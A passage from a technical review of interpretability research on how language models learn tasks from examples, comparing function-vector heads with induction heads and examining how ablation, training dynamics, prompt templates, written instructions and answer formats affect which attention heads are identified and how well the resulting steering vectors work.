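Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads matter by removing 1% to 20% of each model's heads, replacing each removed head's output with its average over their task data. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured how much removing them hurt performance on 19 others, with ten correct examples in each prompt.

In every model, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. To allow for overlap between the two groups, the top 2% of function-vector heads were then left intact when induction heads were removed, and vice versa. With this change, in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector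 heads still reduced it substantially. Setting the heads' outputs to zero, or replacing them with those of other heads, led to the same conclusion.

In the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, both kinds of head had similar effects, unlike in the larger models. Earlier studies of induction heads often used small models, which may be one reason they reached a different conclusion.

Yin and Steinhardt think a bigger reason is the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Using earlier text to predict later tokens and working out a task from examples are both sometimes called in-context learning, but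 they depend on different heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to three newer models, including a standard one, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt performance on prompts with examples more than removing induction heads did. In ordinary text, the harm from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing over a context of 4,096 tokens. In the grown and looped models, induction heads came to matter more than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens.

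This is good evidence that models need the heads that the AIE selects, but the comparison with induction heads somewhat favors them. The AIE selects heads because they raise the probability of right answers in prompts with examples, so removing them should lower accuracy on such prompts. The induction score measures only where a head attends, and a head can attend to the right token without influencing the output much. Testing on different tasks prevents overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage. A fairer comparison would select induction heads by their causal effect on repeated text.

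Induction heads may also compensate for one another when some are removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models and measured how much each model still gained from seeing a block of random tokens repeated. The models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. Removing only a few induction heads may therefore understate how much a model relies on copying. This objection applies less to Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, which removed up to a fifth of all heads.

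### How the heads change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through eight stages of training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared abruptly at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end of training. Many of them had started as induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. They lost that behaviour as their AIE rose, and no function-vector head turned into an induction head.

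Accuracy with examples began to improve when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did. So function-vector heads can't explain the first improvements, even though the finished model depends on them.

Yin and Steinhardt favour the conjecture that a model first learns to copy through induction, then converts some of its induction heads into more useful function-vector heads. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. Their alternative is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. This alternative is hard to reconcile with the damage done by removing function-vector heads that have little induction behaviour. Suppressing induction heads during training would be a more direct test. If function-vector heads then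 failed to develop, the first conjecture would look much stronger.

### Results across model families

Function vectors worked in all five models that Todd and colleagues tested, which came from three families. Da Silva and colleagues repeated the test on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation in both directions.

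They first used settings close to the original ones. They took 2 or 16 heads in models of up to 14 billion parameters and 2 or 64 in larger models, and left the vector at its natural length. They then searched over eight head counts, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths (multipliers on the vector), from 0.5 to 64. They also tested Hendel and colleagues' task vectors. In each case, they tried every layer and kept the best result. The table gives the percentage of model-and-task combinations that reached a given share of the model's five-example accuracy.

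| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default | Function vector, after search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With the default settings, function vectors reached less than half of the five-example accuracy in most cases. Searching for better settings helped a great deal, but the resulting accuracies are optimistic. A model with 32 layers has about 2,000 possible settings, and each was tried on only 50 words, so the best result is partly due to luck. The failures are stronger evidence than the successes, because almost a quarter of the combinations stayed below half despite this upward bias.

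Translation from English was the hardest task for many models. With function vectors, models further trained to follow instructions did better on average than their base versions, but with task vectors they usually did the same or worse. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features, and found nothing that predicted success.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports more favourable results for 12 tasks and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. With the best layer and strength, accuracy on past tenses was between 82% and 98%, far above GPT-J's 19.7%. But accuracy on naming a word's category was 90.2% in a base Gemma model and only 8.5% in a base Llama model. Success correlated strongly (0.72 to 0.87) with how well a model did the task with neither examples nor a vector. A function vector seems to activate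 an ability that the model already has, so it may fail when the model needs the examples for more than identifying the task.

### What a failure means

When a function vector fails, the ranking may have picked the wrong heads, the experimenter may have added the vector at the wrong layer, or the task may be spread over more heads than the vector includes.

The choice of layer is the least likely explanation for Da Silva and colleagues' failures, since they tried every layer. Still, there may be no single layer where adding the summed head outputs works, because those outputs normally enter the model at different layers. In GPT-J, adding each head's output at its own layer worked about as well as adding the sum at one layer, but that may not hold in other models.

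There is better evidence that some tasks are spread across many heads. In GPT-J, two heads were enough to get nearly the best result on the capitals task. In Mistral v0.3 7B, the vector for the same task had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and accuracy kept improving up to 512. The vector's magnitude being too small is unlikely to explain this, because the search could multiply it by up to 64.

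However, a bad ranking could produce much the same pattern. Suppose only ten of the 1,024 heads carry the task, but the ranking places them at random. On average, the top 128 would include only one or two of them and the top 512 would include five, so accuracy would rise slowly even though only a few heads carry the task. Llama 3.1 8B probably has a milder version of this problem. Its important heads differ from task to task, unlike GPT-J's, so a ranking averaged over tasks can miss some of them.

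Pythia 2.8B shows how removal can help to separate these explanations. Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors built from the top 2% of heads to prompts with shuffled examples, and in most of their models this restored most of the accuracy lost through shuffling. Pythia 2.8B was the exception. Yet removing the function-vector heads from the same model did more damage than removing its induction heads, as in the other 11. The ranking had therefore found heads that the model needs, and the problem probably lies in adding their means together at one layer. (Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model's heads may be too small, with 80 dimensions each instead of the 128 found in models of similar size, but they didn't test this.)

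Da Silva and colleagues didn't remove heads, so their failures could have any of these causes. Removing Mistral's top 16 heads while it answers from correct examples would help narrow them down. If accuracy on capitals collapsed, the ranking would be sound and the problem would be the added vector. If accuracy barely changed, the next step would be to try a different ranking, such as one computed on capitals alone. Finding a small set of heads that works would show that the original ranking was the problem, while repeated failure to find one would make it more likely that the task is spread over hundreds of heads.

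## How prompt design changes the ranking

Todd and colleagues ranked GPT-J's heads using one prompt design, with ten examples, "Q:" and "A:" labels, and shuffled answers in the corrupted version. Presenting the same tasks with another layout, fewer examples or a written instruction could change which heads rank highest, what those heads output on average, or how well their function vector works in new prompts.

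To keep these apart, it helps to write down where each ingredient comes from. Suppose the experimenter selects heads on prompts of design $s$ and records their mean outputs on prompts of design $r$. The function vector for task $t$ is then

$$v_t(s, r) = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}_s} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t,r}$$

and the experimenter tests it on prompts of some design $e$. Normally $s$ and $r$ are the same. An experiment that varies only $e$ can show that a vector is portable, but not that another prompt design would have selected the same heads.

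### Using one vector in new templates

Todd and colleagues varied only $e$. They took the function vectors built from the default layout and added them to GPT-J on 20 other templates, which used labels such as "question:" and "answer:", "x:" and "f(x):", or an arrow. They didn't rank the heads again or recompute the means. The table compares the results, averaged over six tasks, with the earlier results for the default layout.

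| Test prompts | No vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Default layout, shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| 20 other layouts, shuffled answers | 32.3% | 76.2% |
| Default layout, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| 20 other layouts, no examples | 6.2% | 40.0% |

Todd and colleagues describe the vector's performance as similar to that with the original template. That seems generous for prompts without examples, where the vector adds 34 percentage points in the new layouts, compared with 52 in the old one. The spread is also large (±13.8 points for shuffled answers and ±16.7 for no examples), so the vector probably did much worse than average in some layouts. Still, the vector clearly isn't tied to the letters "Q" and "A".

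The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J produced the antonym within five tokens of 'The word "x", means' 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5%. It did so 52.7% of the time even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". The English-to-French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after translating the word. The examples had shown only single words, so the vector must contain something broader than word-by-word translation, perhaps that the output should be in French.

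*Steerable but Not Decodable* varied both $r$ and $e$. For each of 12 tasks, it made a vector from each of eight templates and tested it on the other seven, which gives 4,032 pairs over six models. Its vectors are differences between whole residual streams with and without examples. It therefore involves no selection of heads, and its results don't bear on the ranking. These are some of the accuracies for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

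| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capitals | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Most vectors worked almost as well when the template changed, perhaps partly because every template contained a word that identifies the task, such as "opposite" in "The opposite of X is". The test prompt therefore already supplied some of the information the vector was meant to add. The bare queries in Todd and colleagues' test are harder.

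The same experiment shows that similar vectors don't necessarily have similar effects. The task alone explained 40–58% of the variation in how well vectors transferred between templates, and adding the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. So even if a new layout barely changes the direction of the mean outputs, an experimenter still has to test whether the vector works.

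### Examples and written instructions

The best evidence on the ranking comes from Davidson and colleagues, who compared prompts that give ten examples of a task with prompts that describe it in a written instruction, such as "Map country names to their capitals". They used about 50 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, leaving out a few classification tasks because a short instruction often doesn't specify the form of the answer.

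To get the instructions, they gave examples of each task to Llama 3.1 405B and asked it to write prompts for a much smaller model. They collected short and long versions and kept the five that worked best for each task and model. They then followed Todd and colleagues' procedure, with the same numbers of prompts. They averaged the scores over both instruction lengths and three kinds of uninformative instruction, and kept the top 20 heads.

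In Llama 3.2 3B, the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven heads in common (Jaccard index 0.21). In Llama 3.1 8B, they had four (0.11). The instruction-tuned versions of these models had the same overlaps. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average, so the overlap is well above chance but still low.

Sampling noise alone could make two rankings differ, and using one random seed per condition gives no direct estimate of that noise. However, Davidson and colleagues report that the top heads for instructions barely changed with the length of the instruction or the kind of uninformative text. Noise large enough to replace 13 or 16 of the 20 heads should have changed those rankings too, so most of the difference between examples and instructions is probably real.

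The heads for instructions also scored lower. In the four main models, the top 20 heads for examples scored 2.2 to 4.8 times as high on average as the top 20 for instructions. For the top 100 heads, the ratio was only 1.8 to 3.4. This is the basis for the conclusion that information from instructions is spread over more heads.

Some of the gap could come from the corrupted prompts, which differ between the two sets of scores. A change in probability depends on how likely the right answer was before patching, and ten shuffled examples give a model more information than a line of unrelated text does. But a lower starting point should reduce every head's score, and the median head scored about two to six times higher with instructions. This fits a mechanism spread across more heads better than it fits a lower starting point, although the median scores are so close to zero that they are weak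 evidence.

### Swapping heads and activations

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using heads selected with one kind of prompt and mean outputs recorded on the other. All of the mixed vectors did worse than the matched ones. But heads selected with instructions, combined with activations from examples, usually lost less accuracy than the reverse combination. (The exception was in base models tested on shuffled examples.)

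They explain this asymmetry with the heads' mean scores on each kind of prompt:

| Model | Example heads on examples | Instruction heads on examples | Example heads on instructions | Instruction heads on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0139 | 0.0029 | 0.0018 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.0256 | 0.0041 | 0.0027 | 0.0072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0136 | 0.0031 | 0.0010 | 0.0028 |
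| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.0147 | 0.0037 | 0.0019 | 0.0067 |

In every model, instruction heads score higher on examples than example heads do on instructions. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that models infer tasks from instructions partly through heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

The asymmetry in the table reverses if each swapped set is compared with the set selected for that kind of prompt. This comparison is fairer because the best heads score higher on examples than on instructions anyway. On examples, the instruction heads reach 16–25% of the example heads' score, while on instructions, the example heads reach 28–50% of the instruction heads' score. The accuracy results don't settle the direction of the asymmetry either, because the better mixed vector is also the one with activations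 from examples, which may carry a stronger task signal.

Two controls show that the effect of the mixed vectors depends on which heads are used. Vectors made from the heads with the smallest absolute scores had no detectable effect, and vectors made from the heads with the most negative scores often lowered accuracy below the baseline.

In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. But they did poorly on prompts with shuffled examples, and example vectors also did worse outside the setting they came from. Switching from examples to instructions changed which heads were selected, what they output and where the resulting vectors worked.

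### Different heads or different ways of choosing them?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, later found much more overlap between the heads for the two kinds of prompt. They converted each head's output directly into scores for every token and selected heads whose outputs resembled words that describe the task. For example, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "cities" when the task is to name a capital, whether the prompt uses examples or an instruction, and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of the selected heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. In the same model, Davidson and colleagues' top 20 lists had only four heads in common.

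These figures aren't directly comparable. Yang, Li and colleagues chose heads separately for each task and used a lenient criterion. A head qualified if, on at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of its top ten words was on a list of task words. The AIE measures a head's effect on the answer. A head might meet that criterion on both kinds of prompt but rank in the top 20 by AIE on only one, because other heads have larger effects on the other kind.

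The word-based heads have a causal effect. When Yang, Li and colleagues scaled up the heads' mean outputs and patched them into prompts with no task information, accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the means came from examples or instructions. Means from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, didn't have the same effect. So some heads probably carry a shared task signal, and low overlap between two AIE rankings doesn't rule this out.

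They also found that more of these heads were active, and their outputs were larger, on prompts that the model answered correctly. Adding examples tended to increase both the number of active heads and the size of their outputs. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads, the size of their outputs, or both rose with accuracy. A mean recorded on prompts with two examples could therefore be a weaker version of a mean recorded on prompts with ten, even if both come from the same heads.

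Heads can also stay the same while the information passing between them changes. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied a task in which the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. For each prompt, they traced which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. The traces formed distinct clusters, which depended mainly on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller wording changes in Pythia 160M. When they ran the task in four languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. This evidence is indirect here because it concerns what heads receive rather than their average output, but it suggests that a head that appears in two rankings doesn't necessarily do the same job in both.

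### What the corrupted prompt leaves in

One reason for rankings to differ is that a patch can restore only information that the corrupted prompt lacks.

In the invented example below, three heads help a model name capitals. One conveys that the answer should be a single word, another conveys that it should be a city, and the third carries the rule that links each country to its capital. The table shows each head's score with three kinds of corrupted prompt, assuming that the effects add.

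| What the head conveys | Shuffled answers | Examples of another one-word task | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is one word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Answer is a city | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Rule linking country and city | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rule head ranks first when the corrupted prompt is shuffled, but the "city" head ranks first with the other two corrupted prompts, even though the model and clean prompts are the same throughout. Shuffling suits a search for the rule because it keeps the layout and vocabulary. Finding every head that helps convey the task also requires a less closely matched prompt.

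Even shuffling doesn't remove the rule completely, because some answers land back in the right place. Suppose a prompt has $n$ examples and answer $y$ occurs $m_y$ times. After a random shuffle, the expected number of examples that still have the right answer is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_y m_y^2$$

Shuffling the answers in a ten-example prompt leaves some examples with the right answer by chance. On average, this happens to one example if all ten answers are different, and to five if there are two labels that each occur five times, as in judging whether reviews are positive or negative. Rejecting shuffles that leave a right answer in place solves the problem when all the answers are different. With two equally common labels, however, the only shuffle left reverses every label, so the examples still follow a consistent rule.

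The choice of corruption can change which heads stand out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared two corruptions in the same name-completion task, replacing a name and adding random noise to it. With the same output measure, the two methods picked out different sets of heads. The paper reports only that noise can lead to different conclusions, not that its results are illusory.

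Written instructions have no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues tried three replacements. For the instruction "Create an opposing term", they used:

- random tokens about as predictable to the model as the original ones, such as "cabbage(path_info ===";
- real text from Wikipedia, such as "The adult cattle egret";
- an instruction for another task, such as "Provide the plural version".

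All three baselines approximately matched the original instruction in length or probability. The top heads differed little between them, which is reassuring, but Davidson and colleagues point out that the third differs from the others. An instruction to form a plural still conveys that there is a task, so the contrast should favour heads that carry *which* task it is. Random tokens and an encyclopedia sentence convey no task, so they may also favour heads that signal that there is one. The final scores average over all three baselines, so they don't separate these two kinds of head.

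### Separating the rule from the word

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) designed two contrasts to find heads with different roles in one task. They gave Llama 3 70B sequences of random tokens that followed either an ABA rule (the third item repeats the first) or an ABB rule (the third repeats the second). After two complete examples, the model finished a third correctly 95% of the time.

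The table illustrates the contrasts using ordinary words and one example instead of two. The experimenters patched a head's output from the source prompt into the receiving prompt.

| Contrast | Receiving prompt | Its answer | Source prompt | Its answer | Answer if the patch works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | sun car sun, hat pen | hat | car sun sun, pen hat | hat | pen |
| Word | sun car sun, hat pen | hat | sun car sun, pen hat | pen | pen |

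In the rule contrast, both prompts have the answer "hat", so patching a head that carries the word changes nothing. Patching a head that carries "repeat the second item" changes the answer to "pen". In the word contrast, both prompts follow the same rule, so patching a head has an effect only if it carries the particular word. The score is the change in the logit difference between the two answers.

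These contrasts, applied at different token positions, picked out three largely separate groups of heads:

| Contrast | Position patched | Layers | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Last item of each example | Early | Represent each item by its place in the pattern |
| Rule | Last token of the prompt | Middle | Predict which place in the pattern comes next |
| Word | Last token of the prompt | Late | Retrieve the word that fills that place |

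Yang, Campbell and colleagues call the middle group symbolic induction heads. They also computed the ordinary AIE on the same task, with shuffled answers. Across heads, the AIE had a correlation of 0.82 with the symbolic induction score, which had a correlation of only 0.13 with the usual measure of induction heads. On this task, the heads with high AIE seem to be mainly those that carry the rule.

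One would expect this from the design of the AIE. The clean prompts use random tokens, so averaging over them removes most information about any particular word, and a head that retrieves words should score low. The early heads act at the example positions, where the AIE doesn't patch. Yet the model needs all three groups. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one group soon reduced the probability of the right answer to nearly zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only after almost all the heads had been removed.

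The labels are approximate. The outputs of the early and middle heads still held some information about particular words, and the correlation comes from one simple task in one model. But the experiment clearly shows that a description of "the heads for this task" is incomplete unless it specifies the contrast and the position.

### Too few different examples

The clean prompts can also cause problems. In the month-shifting experiment described earlier, function vectors looked stable but made Llama 3.2 3B give a neighbouring month regardless of the shift shown in the examples. The experimenters built vectors for all 12 possible shifts from six sets of months. They kept the number of examples the same, so prompts that drew on fewer months repeated them more often.

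The margin measures which task a vector triggered. It is the share of answers with the right shift minus the share that were next to the queried month. It excludes shifts of 0, 1 and 11 months, where the two outcomes are hard to tell apart. A margin of +1 means the vector always triggers the intended task, and −1 means it always triggers "give a neighbour".

| Months in the examples | Different months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, worst shift | Margin with the vector |
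|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

All of these vectors passed three common checks: the model could do the task from the examples, vectors from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, and adding even the worst set raised accuracy on bare queries from 8% to 26%. But a set can reach about that accuracy while failing on most shifts. One that worked for only three of the twelve shifts (0, 1 and 11 months) would be right 25% of the time.

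Prompts with fewer months made the task easier for the model, so checking its accuracy favoured the bad vectors. The model did as well on months left out of the examples, so it hadn't just memorised the pairs. Unfamiliar months didn't explain the bad vectors' results, because vectors from September to December had a margin of exactly −1 even on queries from those four months. None of the 672 combinations of layer and strength tried with the bad vectors gave a positive margin.

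They suggest that a few repeated months leave the task underdetermined, and that "next" and "previous" are the nearest familiar tasks. This is plausible but incomplete. The model still inferred the right shift from the prompt itself, so the information must have reached the answer by a route the vector missed. Low diversity also weakens the corrupted prompts. If nine examples use three months three times each, the formula above gives three right answers after shuffling, instead of one when all nine months differ. The experimenters didn't report whether the ranking of heads changed, and they tested only one model and one family of tasks.

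### What to report about the prompts

A ranking is hard to interpret or repeat without a full description of the prompts behind it. For the clean prompts, the description should include the exact template, the number of examples, the number of different inputs and answers among them, and the rule for discarding prompts that the model gets wrong. For the corrupted prompts, it should include how they were made, what they still have in common with the clean ones, and how many examples kept their right answers by chance. It should also include the average probability of the right answer before patching, because this limits how high a head can score.

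A paper that tests a function vector on new prompts should state whether it selected the heads again, recomputed only their means, or reused the old vector. It should also report the model's wrong answers. In the month experiment, these answers were enough to expose the problem without extra runs.

An experimenter who claims that a ranking holds across prompt designs has to repeat the ranking with each design, count the shared heads, and compare that count with the overlap between repeated samples of the *same* design. Suppose two samples with one template share seven of their top ten heads. If two different templates also share seven, there is no sign that the template matters, but if they share only two, it probably does. Besides the resampling described earlier, Méloux and colleagues test their selections on new data of the same type and on paraphrased prompts.

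## Causing the right answer versus encoding the task in every format

A head can have a high AIE because it carries the task itself, such as "give the opposite", or because it carries something narrower, such as "write an English word that is the opposite". Mean-activation patching can't distinguish these cases when the clean and corrupted prompts share a format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore compared the heads that cause right answers with the heads whose outputs reflect the task the same way in every format.

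The experiments used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice prompts, where the model picks a lettered option. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

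### Representational similarity analysis

To find heads that encode a relation in every format, they used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience. It compares the outputs that different prompts produce, without any need to interpret a single output. For one head, the steps are:

1. Run the model on every prompt and record the head's output at the last token.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
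3. Make a table with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a relation and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Correlate the similarities with the table, using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on the order of the values and not on their sizes.

The correlation is the head's concept score. The invented example below has four prompts, one for each combination of two relations and two formats, so there are six pairs of prompts.

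| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Same format | Similarity, head X | Similarity, head Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym choice | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Category open, category choice | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Antonym open, category open | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym choice, category choice | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Antonym open, category choice | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Antonym choice, category open | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

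Head X's outputs are most alike when two prompts share a relation, so its similarities have a correlation of 0.83 with the "same relation" column and 0 with the "same format" column. For head Y, the two correlations are reversed. Even a perfect head can't reach a correlation of 1, because the column has only two values and many pairs tie. In the real experiment, about 14% of the 550,725 pairs share a relation, so the highest possible correlation is about 0.60.

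A concept vector is the same kind of sum as a function vector, but over the heads with the highest concept scores.

### Two sets of heads

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to 0) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90 across all seven relations. The function vector for a multiple-choice antonym question is therefore much more similar to the one for a multiple-choice category question than to the one for an open-ended antonym question. Concept vectors grouped prompts mainly by relation, but their average similarity of 0.55 within a question type shows that they also kept some information about the format.

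The two rankings also selected mostly different heads. The table compares the overlap with what two random selections would share on average.

| Model | Shared in top 20 | By chance | Shared in top 100 | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |

Opiełka and colleagues describe the two sets as largely distinct, which is fair for the highest-ranked heads. But the top 100 lists share three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, so a head's causal effect and its concept score are somewhat related.

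Function vectors still grouped the multiple-choice prompts together when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter. The difference between formats therefore does not seem to arise only because a multiple-choice answer is a letter and an open-ended answer is a word. Multiple-choice prompts may stand apart because they already contain the answer. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of the two Llama models, found that function-vector heads were especially sensitive to whether the model had to extract its answer from the prompt or generate it.

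The earlier study also shows that a model can do a task even when this method detects no format-independent representation of it. For antonyms, categories and translation, the best head had a concept score of 0.75, and a perfect head would have scored about 0.82. For "previous" and "next", no head scored above 0.16, yet Llama 3.1 70B got 98% of these items right in familiar lists such as weekdays. A format-independent representation might still exist in a non-linear form that cosine similarity misses.

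### Steering with each kind of vector

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of one relation and two of English-to-French translation. The models tended to translate the query. The researchers then added a vector for the first relation to the residual stream at the last token, using vectors recorded on each of the three formats.

For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token's probability each antonym vector increased the most.

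| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The token "su" is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet", and the bracket precedes the letter in a multiple-choice answer. The function vectors therefore carried the format, either along with the relation or instead of it.

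Across relations, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, but that effect often shrank a lot when the formats differed, especially if the vectors came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the format. With concept vectors, the prompt still determined the language of the answer. On Spanish prompts, concept vectors recorded on English antonyms made the Spanish antonym more likely, but not the English one.

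Concept vectors can strengthen a task that the prompt's examples suggest, but they rarely make a model perform a task that the prompt doesn't already contain. On bare queries in Opiełka and colleagues' 2025 study, function vectors succeeded about 50% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B model, while concept vectors succeeded 14% and 2% of the time.

The advantage of concept vectors on multiple choice may depend on the settings. For the ambiguous prompts in the 2026 study, the experimenters chose the number of heads and the strength that worked best on average across formats. The resulting vectors used one to five heads and were multiplied by 10 or 15, whereas function vectors are usually unscaled sums of 20 or 100 heads. In the 2025 study, which used three heads for concept vectors and the usual numbers for function vectors, both kinds lost almost all their effect when they came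 from multiple-choice prompts.

### Patching across formats

The AIE might miss concept heads because the inserted means normally come from the same format as the corrupted prompt, which could favour heads tied to that format. As a control, Opiełka and colleagues recorded means in one format and patched them into corrupted prompts in another. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Means recorded on | Patched into | Highest AIE | Top five heads shared with the usual top five |
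|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

None of the top five concept heads appeared in any of the six lists. The same few function-vector heads appeared repeatedly, particularly one in layer 31 and one in layer 35.

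The control is convincing for open-ended prompts but weak for multiple choice, where the best head raised the right answer's probability by only one or two percentage points. This may be because the right letter depends on the order of the options, which an average over other prompts can't contain. An overlap of one or two heads out of five is still far more than chance would produce in a model with 5,120 heads, but we can learn little from such small effects about how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

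If the heads stay the same while function vectors change direction, the heads' outputs must differ between formats. Opiełka and colleagues checked this with three heads that ranked in the top ten for each format separately. Within multiple-choice prompts, these heads' outputs grouped by relation. Between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts, their outputs for the same relation were nearly orthogonal. Most of what these heads write therefore depends on the format, so an experimenter who moves to a new format may be able to keep the same heads but should measure their mean outputs again.

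Outputs from different formats can be nearly orthogonal and still share a task signal. Suppose each output is the sum of a task component of length 1 and a format component of length 3, and that different components are all orthogonal to each other. Two relations in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, which matches the observed 0.90. The same relation in two formats has a similarity of only 1/10, even though its task component is identical in both. A small shared component could explain how means from multiple-choice prompts raised the right answer's probability by up to 23 points in open-ended English. It would also fit the finding in *Steerable but Not Decodable* that cosine similarity barely predicts whether a vector transfers. Subtracting each format's average output before comparing what remains would help test for it.

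### Which changes of format matter

Changing from examples to instructions gave a different result. Davidson and colleagues' two lists of 20 heads for Llama 3.1 8B had only four in common. But different heads can still do the same job. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies a task about which objects are in which boxes, and compares the heads a model uses when the text describes a box's contents with those it uses when the text puts an object into a box. One group of heads barely overlapped between the two cases, yet patching that group from one case to the other transferred the objects more accurately than patching any other group.

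Changing the language seems to matter less than changing from open-ended questions to multiple choice. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, ranked heads separately for translation from English into French, German and Spanish. The three directions shared eight of their top ten heads in Gemma 2 2B, seven in Llama 3.2 3B and six in Tiny Aya. A vector from one direction also raised the rank of correct translations in other languages, including Hindi and Japanese, among possible next tokens. But a word can rise thousands of places without becoming the model's answer. Similarly, in Opiełka and colleagues' larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the answer towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts did. The vectors seem to carry a general signal to use a foreign language.

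In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task of naming the emotions in a sentence, in five languages. They selected the heads once, on an unrelated task, and recorded new mean activations for each language. On English sentences, Qwen3-8B's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed and false labels, was 36.4 without a vector, 53.7 with the English vector, and between 50.5 and 54.4 with vectors from the other four languages. The language of the examples made little difference on this task, which always called for the same kind of emotion labels.

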